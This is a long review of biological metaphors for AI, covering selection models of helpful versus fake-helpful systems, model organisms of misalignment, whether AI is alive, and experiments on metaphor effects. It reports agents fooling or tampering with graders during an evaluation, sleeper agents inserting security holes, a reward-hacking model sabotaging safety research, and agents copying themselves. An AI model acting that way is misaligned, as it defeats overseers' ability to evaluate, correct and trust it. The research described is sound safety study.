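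The model also tests whether punishment can domesticate AI systems. People allow fewer copies of systems they judge to be self-serving, but they misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent, and copying itself outside human control reduces it by 20 per cent.

| Penalty | Self-serving | Really helpful | Faking it | Outside control |
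|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer copies | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% fewer copies | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% fewer copies | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The type with the highest growth, in bold, takes over. Genuinely helpful systems win only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range they lose, because the penalty also falls on helpful systems that people have misjudged, while the fakers escape it. If people misjudged only one system in twenty, helpful systems would win even under the harshest penalty. Boudry's comparison with dogs therefore works best where evaluators are accurate.

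Helpfulness that depends on such penalties may disappear once they end. If helpful systems then leave 5 per cent fewer successors per generation than self-serving ones, and AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to self-serving systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in that time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

### Copies that succeed or fail together

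Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying a rule in the other 20 per cent. All copies of an agent face the same reward, and only those that took the rewarded action get copied. An agent whose copies always pursue the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule, which happens after five generations on average. If a share *f* of the copies pursues the task, long-run growth depends on 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*). This is highest when *f* is 0.8, even though a single copy that pursues the task with 80 per cent probability succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always pursues it.

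Brennan and colleagues point out that the result depends on the shared reward. If each customer judged each copy separately, agents that always pursued the task would win. They would also win in a test environment that scores only the task, so a company that chooses agents by such tests will tend to keep the ones that ignore rules.

The paper opens with an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded them. The incident shows that agents try to fool evaluators, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish how these agents came to do so. Gradient descent could have produced this behavior without any selection among whole systems.

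Lo and Zhao use the same kind of environment to compare how fast systems adapt. One action succeeds 40 per cent of the time until a sudden change raises this to 60 per cent, when only one system in 10,000 behaves in the new best way. Natural selection among fixed behaviours takes about 145 generations to remove 99 per cent of the lost growth. If systems also learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, it takes 22. If they also try one new variant of themselves in each generation, it takes about 6.

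The extra speed helps only if the evaluator has the right target. When the target is wrong, systems that search more reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured scores keep improving. Natural selection can still correct the mistake, because it acts on real results instead of the evaluator's scores, but it may be very slow. If the best share is 0.60 and the evaluator aims for 0.55, the few systems with the right behaviour gain only about half a per cent per generation on the rest, and would need roughly 1,800 generations to outnumber them. Natural selection corrects the mistake in this model because Lo and Zhao treat success in the real environment as the goal. Hendrycks warns about environments in which the systems that succeed are ones people would not want.

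## AI as an organism, a species or a form of life

Many writers on AI borrow ideas from biology besides natural selection. AI researchers speak of "growing" models and studying "model organisms", mostly as names for their methods. A few scientists and technology executives go further and describe AI as a form of life, a digital species or humanity's heir.

### Grown, not built

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeated a saying of his co-founder Chris Olah that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compared training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, because people set the conditions but don't design the resulting structure. Yudkowsky and Soares call one chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted".

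The comparison is accurate about where a model's behaviour comes from. When ordinary software rejects a password, a programmer can find the line of code that checks it. No line of code makes a language model flatter people or write in rhyme. Those behaviours come from billions of weights set by gradient descent, and even the model's developers have to study the finished model to find out how it produces them.

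Calling a model "grown" can also make a company's decisions look like accidents of nature. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests looked good. Nobody wrote the flattery, but OpenAI is still responsible for it because its staff chose the data, the reward and the release date.

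### Building a flaw to study it

Biologists study mice and fruit flies because they can breed them quickly and control their conditions. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a similar approach for AI in the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Their model organisms are AI models, often small ones, that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared this to giving laboratory mice a disease in order to understand it.

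Researchers build flaws into models because natural ones are hard to measure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers usually don't know for certain whether an ordinary model is misaligned, and that many things in its training could be responsible. One of the paper's model organisms was trained on conversations in which users always gave correct answers and the model always confirmed them. Its flaw is that it also confirms users' wrong answers.

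Training a model on bad answers in one subject can also make it misaligned in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three model organisms, each trained on bad answers about medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times, and between 27 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

The evidence a model organism provides depends on how much researchers did to produce its bad behaviour. Hubinger's post describes a spectrum. At one end, researchers plant the behaviour, which shows only that a model can have it. At the other, the behaviour arises in realistic training despite developers' efforts to prevent it, which is evidence of how likely it is. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave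 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment belongs near the first end of the spectrum because the researchers planted the behaviour. It shows that safety training can leave this kind of flaw in place, but not that ordinary training would create one. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger discussed whether such models properly represent deception that a model develops by itself.

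### The same quirk, planted seven ways

Researchers also use model organisms to test interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings. The tests are informative only if a planted flaw is about as hard to find as a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) checked whether the way researchers plant a flaw affects how easy it is to find.

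1. They chose three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.
2. They gave these quirks to small language models by seven training methods, which produced 61 organisms. Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished model. The seventh works it into data from a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.
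3. They trained 96 further models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk.
4. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With one exception, the rates for each quirk were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the seventh method.
5. They applied four tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. One of these, the logit lens, translates activations from partway through the computation into words.

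The tools' success varied greatly with the training method, although the quirks were about equally strong. Organisms made by the seventh method were often harder to interpret than the others, and the imitators were generally much harder still. No ranking of the other methods held for every quirk, tool and model.

A tool's score on such a test therefore depends partly on who built the organisms. Suppose a tool finds the quirk in 80 per cent of organisms made one way and 20 per cent of those made another way. The same tool would score 74 per cent if nine-tenths of the organisms were of the first kind, but 26 per cent if nine-tenths were of the second.

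*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a quirk often damages the rest of the model. Two of the cake organisms showed their quirk equally often, in about 71 per cent of cases, but one answered ordinary questions by repeating itself. Across 19 organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So both damage and realistic training can make a quirk harder to read. Even if existing tests make the tools look too good, taking a fixed amount off a tool's score can't correct for both effects.

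As a partial repair, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the original model's weights, *W*₀, with the organism's, *W*₁, to get (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁, where *q* is between 0 and 1. A lower *q* restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the quirk.

### From mouse to human, and from built flaw to natural one

Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in adult mice. These results alone don't show whether it endangers people, since rats and mice are both rodents and look about equally similar to humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel uses this case in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA. Mice have an enzyme that quickly makes the compound harmless, while the enzymes of rats and humans do this much less well. Rats are therefore the better guide, and studies of people who ate contaminated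 food have confirmed that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans.

This reasoning seems circular. To know that rats resemble humans in the right way, a scientist must know how the poison works in humans, and someone who knew that would not need to study rats. Steel answers that scientists need to compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ. They can often skip the early stages if any difference there would show up at a later stage they can check.

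In AI, a model organism differs most from the natural case at the first stage, because researchers chose its training data to produce the flaw. Applying findings from the organism to the natural case therefore requires evidence that the later stages match. Researchers would first have to find what inside the organism produces the flaw, and confirm it by switching that part off. They should do this in organisms made by several methods, since a mechanism found in only one kind may come from the method. They would then look for the same mechanism in a model that picked up the flaw without anyone planting it. If switching it off there also removed the flaw, they would have good reason to apply other findings from the organism.

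Natural cases for such a test now exist. OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted during a training run that nobody designed to have that effect. Other cases fall between the two ends of the spectrum. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that had read documents about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12 per cent of trials it also tried to sabotage a piece of safety research, which nobody had trained it to do.

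A commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* was too strict in objecting that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" reveal little about what a model would do by itself. The amount of help a model needs is itself a measurement, and if it falls with each new generation, models are probably getting closer to misbehaving without help. Model organisms can also give reassurance. According to the post, if ordinary training removed the deception from every organism, deception would be less likely to survive in practice.

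### The biology of a language model

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in March 2025. Part of the paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models produce one token at a time, so Haiku might have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

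1. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to reproduce much of what Haiku computes. It consists of features, units that are each active for only a small range of inputs. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it.
2. For a particular prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token. They drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.
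3. They tested the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Haiku began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". Haiku had chosen the last word in advance and written the line to lead up to it. The researchers had expected to find no such planning.

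Lindsey and colleagues compared their situation to that of biologists. Evolution follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms, and a simple training method likewise produces intricate networks. The comparison suggested examining particular cases closely before looking for general laws, and treating the tools as microscopes. The third step also resembles how geneticists disable a gene to find out what it does.

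The finding doesn't depend on the comparison with biology, since the intervention would be equally good evidence without it. Models differ from organisms in one way that helps researchers, who can read every weight and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. Von Neumann complained that neurologists of his time had no instrument finer than a fire hose. Even so, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

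### Does AI meet the definition of life?

In *A New Form Of Life*, William Haseltine (2026), a former Harvard Medical School professor who has founded several biotechnology companies, makes the much stronger claim that AI is literally alive. He defines a living system as one that reproduces, produces variants, selects among them and takes energy from its surroundings to do so. It needs no cells, carbon or nervous system. He thinks viruses qualify, although a virus's genes do nothing until they enter a cell. He argues that AI systems also meet this definition.

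Whether AI counts as alive depends on the definition of life, and biologists have not agreed on one. Textbooks often list characteristics of life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* explains. In his newsletter Friday's Elk, the science writer Carl Zimmer includes metabolism and homeostasis, the ability to keep internal conditions steady, among the hallmarks scientists use. In the 1990s, a NASA panel produced a well-known definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", which excludes software. The table uses four common criteria.

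| Criterion | A bacterium | An AI model | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Turns food into energy and into its own parts | Runs on electricity, which does not become new chips or weights | No |
| Reproduction | Copies its DNA and builds a second cell | People or programs copy its weights to other chips | Partly |
| Self-maintenance | Repairs its DNA and keeps its chemistry steady | Technicians replace broken chips, and the weights stay the same without power | No |
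| Evolution | Mutates, and the variants that grow best spread | Companies make variants and keep the ones they prefer | Partly |

Haseltine's criterion of energy use is much weaker than metabolism, because even a kettle takes energy from its surroundings. A bacterium also uses the energy it takes in to make more of itself. Haseltine could reply that viruses have no metabolism either, but that is one reason many biologists don't count them as alive.

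AI models also differ from viruses in how they reproduce. A virus's genes direct the cell's machinery to copy them. A model's weights usually play no part in their own copying, and the command that copies them would work on any other file. AI agents can be closer to viruses in this respect. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that agents built on two open models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. Those agents did direct the copying, but the researchers had told them to.

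Some critics object that AI cannot be alive because it depends on hardware and electricity that people provide. Haseltine answers that all life depends on its surroundings, since viruses need cells and humans need air and food. This is a good answer to the objection as he states it, but AI's dependence is closer to a virus's than to a human's. Air and food don't assemble a human in the way that factories and engineers assemble a data centre.

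Some specialists are more cautious than Haseltine about evolution. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in 2026 about AI that evolves. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think such systems may open a new epoch and expect them to be particularly hard to control. They therefore treat part of what Haseltine says is already here as still to come.

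His definition may also include too much. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a computer world in which short programs copied themselves with errors and competed for memory and processor time. They reproduced, varied and underwent selection, and they ran on electricity. If they were alive, today's AI is not the second form of life, because Tierra's programs came before it. The astrobiologist Sara Walker goes further in *AI Is Life*, where she holds that technology in general is life. On that view the label fits AI, but it would also fit a bicycle, so it doesn't distinguish AI from other technology.

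### What would follow if AI were alive?

Haseltine's definition of life is little help in predicting what AI will do. Animals flee from danger because their ancestors that did so left more offspring. An AI system could have the features that the definition lists without having that evolutionary history, so we can't infer that it will protect itself just because it counts as alive.

Haseltine also calls the new form of life an "inevitable result of the fundamental laws of the universe". He traces its origins through the strong nuclear force, gravity and the stars that made the heavier elements. All of these had to exist before anyone could build a data centre, or any other object, but a necessary condition doesn't make its result inevitable. Haseltine doesn't claim to know how things will turn out, and in a later passage, quoted in Huffman's *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between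 AI and Humans?* (2026), he gives a range of outcomes "from extinction to partnership". Huffman adds that AI might do better in space, where energy and materials are plentiful, and so have little reason to fight over the Earth. That is a guess about what AI will need, and its merit doesn't depend on whether AI is alive.

Claims about rights often rely on two meanings of the word "life". In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. He concludes that computers are poor candidates for consciousness and that trying to build conscious AI is a bad idea. By "life" he means bodies that regulate and sustain themselves, which AI models don't do. Haseltine's essay counts AI as alive, but in a sense that also covers influenza, for which nobody proposes rights. It would therefore be a mistake to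 combine the two claims and reason that AI is alive, that living things can be conscious, and so that AI may have feelings people should respect.

In *Ingressing Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin (2026) argues that there is no sharp line between organisms and machines, because non-physical patterns shape both to different degrees. He proposes that some of these patterns are kinds of mind. He expects a great variety of new beings that matter morally, and wants an ethics for living with them. If he is right, a being's moral importance does not depend on meeting a list of biological criteria. But showing that a particular AI system has a mind would still require separate evidence. The lack of a sharp line does not provide it, because two things can differ greatly even when no sharp line separates them.

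### A species, an heir or part of a cell

Other writers set aside the definition of life and place AI in natural history, using comparisons that suggest different futures. In a TED talk in April 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had just become head of Microsoft AI, suggested that people think of AI as "something like a new digital species". Some see AI as humanity's heir. The writer Venkatesh Rao compares the arrival of AI with the origin of complex cells.

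| Picture | Risk | Rights | Inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital species | A rival, a pest or a partner, depending on the species one has in mind | AI may have interests of its own | The species is already arriving, but people can shape it |
| Heir to humanity | Human extinction may be acceptable | AI's interests may outweigh those of people | AI is the next step in evolution |
| Part of a complex cell | People may survive but lose their independence | The rights of separate individuals may no longer fit | Complex cells did arise, but nothing guarantees a repeat |

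Suleyman asked his audience not to take the phrase too literally. He wanted a metaphor to help people see how much was changing and what limits AI would need. The phrase is hard to take literally anyway, because one standard definition of a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another. It is unclear whether the AI counterpart of such a group would be one model, one company's models or all AI systems, so the first of the five questions has no answer.

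As with wolves and dogs, the conclusion depends mostly on which species one chooses. Someone who thinks of rats on an island will expect AI to drive out its competitors. *Are AIs Like Animals?* considers mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. Very different species may make better partners, because each can do things the other can't and they are less likely to want the same resources. Fungi, for example, supply tree roots with minerals in return for sugar. Both arguments have the same form, so calling AI a species does not support either.

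In an August 2025 essay, Suleyman warned that AI systems would soon seem conscious and that people would campaign for their rights and welfare. He urged companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person". Yet his own description of AI as a "species" makes it easier to conclude that AI deserves such protections. The two positions are consistent if he meant "species" only figuratively, but readers who accept the metaphor have some reason to ask what people owe AI systems.

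### Humanity's heir

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book. In 2014, Elon Musk posted that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and in 2025 that it increasingly looked as though they were. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is not needed afterwards. Ginevra Davis discusses both posts in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* and calls the logic of superintelligence "inexorable".

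Describing humans as a bootloader for superintelligence assumes, without showing, that starting one up is their purpose. A bootloader has a purpose because an engineer gave it one. Nobody designed people to start up a superintelligence, so doing that would not have been their purpose even if they do eventually build one.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes the news site Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution, and who would hand the world over to it even if humans died out. They think it wrong to align AI with human values, because AI might become morally better than people. Torres objects that the label hides a wider group who also want "posthumans" to replace our species, but who hope to be transformed into those posthumans themselves.

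Evolution branches, and old branches often continue beside new ones, so it has no "next step" that must replace what came before. Bacteria have lived on Earth for more than three billion years and still live alongside animals. The idea of a "rightful" successor comes from the law of inheritance, and even there an heir usually has to wait. Parents can be glad that their children will outlive them without thinking that the children are entitled to push them aside.

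The biologist PZ Myers complained about this sort of borrowing in *Biology don't care* (Pharyngula, 2026). He wrote that AI advocates in an online conversation used the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". The complaint is fair about the ladder that places AI one rung above humanity, but it doesn't apply to everyone who compares AI with living things, since Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists themselves.

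Successionists can give up the view of evolution as a ladder and still make the moral argument that a world full of AI systems would be better if those systems had richer experiences and behaved better than people. That argument needs evidence that AI systems have experiences at all and a reason why the better world requires people to disappear, and neither comes from natural history. The e/acc writers, who have no particular allegiance to biological life, also lack both.

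### People as mitochondria

About two billion years ago, a bacterium began to live permanently inside another simple cell. Its descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. These cells also keep their genes in a nucleus. Rao (2026), in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, suggests that human culture is going through a similar change, with people in the role of mitochondria and AI in the role of the nucleus. He thinks people argue too soon about whether AI is good or bad, before asking what it is, and offers the comparison as a "pre-moral, pre-ethical framing device".

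The comparison accounts for AI's human origins, which the image of a rival species leaves out. As Rao points out, language models are built from an enormous store of human writing, and people and AI systems now influence each other in the same digital spaces.

The comparison with mitochondria is much weaker on shared reproduction, which joined the two original cells into one organism. Mitochondria pass to the next generation inside the host's cells, so neither partner can leave descendants without the other. Over time, mitochondria also lost most of their genes, many of them to the nucleus. Human mitochondria keep 37 and cannot live alone. People can have children without AI, and companies can copy models regardless of human births. Rao is writing about culture rather than genes, and people and models are more closely connected in culture because they learn from each other. But people can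 still pass on ideas without a model.

Biologists have studied the question more literally. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) asks whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. It identifies early signs in people's growing dependence on AI, and says the outcome depends on how societies govern it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers several routes, including one in which AI never reproduces but shapes human evolution as a lasting part of people's surroundings, and another in which AI systems reproduce and form partnerships with humans. Rainey also cites a more harmful precedent, in which a few cancers began as part of an animal's body and became separate lineages that evolve independently, such as one that Tasmanian devils spread by biting each other.

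When people and machines combine, the people become a source of danger. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* suggests that even if AI has no desire to dominate, people do, and may bring that desire to the partnership. The owners of AI could grow rich while others lose their jobs. This argument is about people and property, and it doesn't need the comparison with cells.

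Rao has since argued, according to MindBlog's *The Profligacy Principle* (2026), that people who face something really new should produce many competing descriptions before deciding which they need. This fits Bartha's account of how inquiry begins. But someone must still choose among the descriptions later, and one that makes no prediction gives them no basis for choosing. Rao's own description could yield a prediction. If people are becoming like mitochondria, they should steadily lose the ability to do without AI, which researchers could measure by having people work without it for a time.

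### Counting individuals

Selin Nugen's *Darwin in the machine* (2025) examines evolutionary language in evolutionary computing, which uses variation and selection to solve problems, in Artificial Life, which builds lifelike systems, and in writing on existential risk. She argues that such stories present AI systems as separate and autonomous individuals, a criticism that applies to most of the pictures above. She accepts that evolution can inspire researchers, but wants them to be clear about the limits of the comparison and to work with scholars in other fields, because these stories affect how people deal with machines.

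It is hard to say what would count as a single AI organism. A model with one set of weights may run on thousands of chips and carry on a million conversations at once, each with its own instructions and text. This could be one organism, a million, or none. If each conversation is an organism, it dies when the user closes the browser window. If the weights are the organism, it survives as long as someone keeps a copy. If the organism also includes the company that trains the model, sets its instructions and pays for its electricity, then much of what looks like a new creature's behaviour is the company's.

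Defenders of the metaphor can point out that biologists also have trouble counting organisms, since a grove of aspens may be a single plant with thousands of trunks. Biologists handle this by choosing a unit for a purpose, such as tracking which genes spread, and they can explain the choice. Writers on AI can do the same. Someone studying how copies of a model fail together should count files of weights, because copies run from the same file share its faults. If the question is who should pay for the harm a model does, they should start with the company.

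## What metaphors do to readers, lawmakers and researchers

People who picture a model as a creature may overlook the company that trains and runs it. Only experiments can show whether a word has such an effect, and the best-known experiments used descriptions of crime.

### A beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The crime figures were the same in every report, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Four online experiments varied the design.

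| What people read | Answers analysed | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report with several beast or virus phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| A report with one such word, in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| The word alone, then a report without it | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a list of issues to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
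| The same, with the word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The third and fifth rows suggest how the effect works. Merely thinking about beasts made no difference, and neither did a metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor changes how people understand what comes next. For example, "Defense systems have weakened" means something different in a story about a predator than in one about an infection. Few people noticed the influence. Between 3 and 15 per cent named the metaphor as the part of the report that mattered most to them, and most of the others pointed to the statistics.

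In the three experiments where the metaphor had an effect, it shifted answers by about 17 points or more, compared with a gap of 8 points between Republicans and everyone else. That comparison made the study famous, but it has not held up well.

### The effect shrinks

In Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people chose from a list of measures instead of writing their own, and the metaphor still seemed to sway them. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated this but added a group that read that crime was a "problem", and versions of the report without phrases that might support the metaphor, such as the one about weakened defenses. In two of the four experiments, people also ranked the measures before they read the report.

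None of the experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 people each, which gave them less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Steen and colleagues scored each person's top two measures from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Reading the report affected people's choices, whichever version they saw. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

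In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) traced the disagreement to one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people rated it 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined 350 of Steen and colleagues' answers with 526 new ones, the result depended on how they classified that measure.

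| Neighbourhood watch classed as | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement, as in 2011 | 54% | 61% |
| Reform, as in 2014 | 34% | 30% |

The new ratings justify reclassifying the answer, but a finding that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile. Their next experiment is better evidence because it left out the ambiguous measure. Of 521 people who had to choose between police patrols and better schools, 61 per cent chose patrols after reading that crime was a beast and 53 per cent after reading that it was a virus. In the same experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the effect of the metaphor.

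Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. They found the effect only by excluding 30 mixed answers and using a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. When they counted mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

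A metaphor can probably move opinion by a few percentage points if it comes early in a text. That could decide a close vote, but it leaves most people's minds unchanged. The experiments behind this estimate measured answers about a fictional city within minutes. People who hear the same metaphor for years might absorb it more deeply, or stop noticing it.

### From crime to AI

Researchers have also tested metaphors for chatbots. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites studies that presented a chatbot as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional and measured how warm and competent it seemed to users. In one of these studies, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) varied the description of a chatbot shown to 260 people but kept its behaviour the same. People rated it more highly when the description suggested low competence, perhaps because it then exceeded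 their expectations.

The crime and chatbot experiments give only indirect evidence about the effects of comparing AI to a chain reaction, natural selection or a new species. Rating a chatbot after using it is very different from forecasting the future of AI or choosing a law. A direct test would give everyone the same figures on AI research, with each person seeing one of three headings, "intelligence explosion", "AI grows up" or "research gets faster". It would then ask how soon they expected superhuman AI and which laws they supported, and repeat the questions a week later. Steen and colleagues calculated that detecting a small effect with three versions takes at least 967 people, so an experiment with a few hundred could easily miss it.

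### What people say, and why they disagree

Anthis and colleagues studied the language people already use about AI. They used computers to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts into topics, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether developers design AI systems from the top down or abilities emerge as the systems grow, whether an AI system is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind", and whether to speed up or slow down. The phrase "grown, not built" belongs to the first debate, and "digital species" to the second.

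Such data can show which metaphors people use and how that changes over time, but not how those metaphors affect people. If newspapers used more explosion metaphors in a month when the public became more worried, the release of a powerful new model could explain both. People also choose metaphors that fit what they already believe, so someone may talk of alien minds because they are worried about AI.

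For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. On whether AI threatens human survival, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Definitions and values played a larger part in disputes over AI companions.

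Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, compared with 9 per cent of their factual claims. An analogy can serve as a definition in an argument. In one of the study's examples, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require a "perpetual safety machine", and that perpetual motion is impossible.

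Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. Such machines are impossible because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, but those laws don't forbid software that stays safe. The comparison therefore fits only if permanent control is impossible for some other reason, which is what Yampolskiy is trying to show. He argues that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code elsewhere. Researchers can investigate these reasons, and the comparison doesn't make them any stronger.

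Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the arguments are sound, and they analyse only what speakers said in public. Yampolskiy may have reached his view through the points about software and added the machine metaphor later to explain it.

### How an analogy selects a law

In *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed the role of metaphors in policy. He collected 55 descriptions of AI, including a brain, an alien, an evolutionary process and the new electricity. He argues that such descriptions can influence what engineers build, how scholars study AI's effects, which problems politicians take up, which remedies they consider, and how legislators and judges treat the technology.

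One of his examples is cybernetics, which Soviet campaigners denounced in the early 1950s as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison of people with machines. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as tools for human thinkers, and many worked on managing large, complex systems instead of imitating thought. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA ran a $1 billion programme from 1983 to 1993 to build "machines that think". The Soviet campaign was also an attack on American influence, so it is hard to say how much of this difference came from rejecting the analogy.

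A comparison can also lead officials to favor a familiar kind of institution. Officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. Those who compare it to nuclear power tend to propose an inspection agency, and those who compare it to climate change tend to propose a scientific panel.

Artists brought copyright lawsuits against the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, image generators trained on existing pictures. The artists' lawyers called the models "sophisticated collage tools". Critics of the lawsuits compared a model to an art inspector who measures every picture in every possible way.

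| | Collage tool | Art inspector |
|---|---|---|
| What training does | Stores compressed copies of pictures | Records measurements of pictures |
| What a new picture is | A mixture of the stored copies | A new work that draws on the measurements |
| What follows in law | The company has copied protected work | Copyright law does not apply, or the use is fair |

The legal conclusion drawn from each comparison, collage or inspector, depends on an assumption about whether the model contains copies of its training pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than two billion pictures, and its weights take up about four gigabytes, which is less than two bytes per picture and far too little to store them all. But in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the model to reproduce about a hundred of its training pictures almost exactly. Most of these had appeared many times in the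 training data. The collage comparison is therefore wrong about all but a few of the pictures. The inspector comparison is also flawed, because an inspector can measure a painting without copying it, while developers download copies of the pictures before training begins. A judge who knows these facts can apply the law to them without relying on either comparison.

### Words with two meanings

Some comparisons are hard to notice because they have become technical terms. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words such as "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment", which have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. They call it "glosslighting" when a speaker evokes the everyday meaning but can fall back on the technical one if anyone objects. In their view, the speaker need not intend to mislead; it is enough that the effect is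 foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

A well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, leaves open in its text whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Readers who see only the title, which says the method "Elicits Reasoning", miss that caveat.

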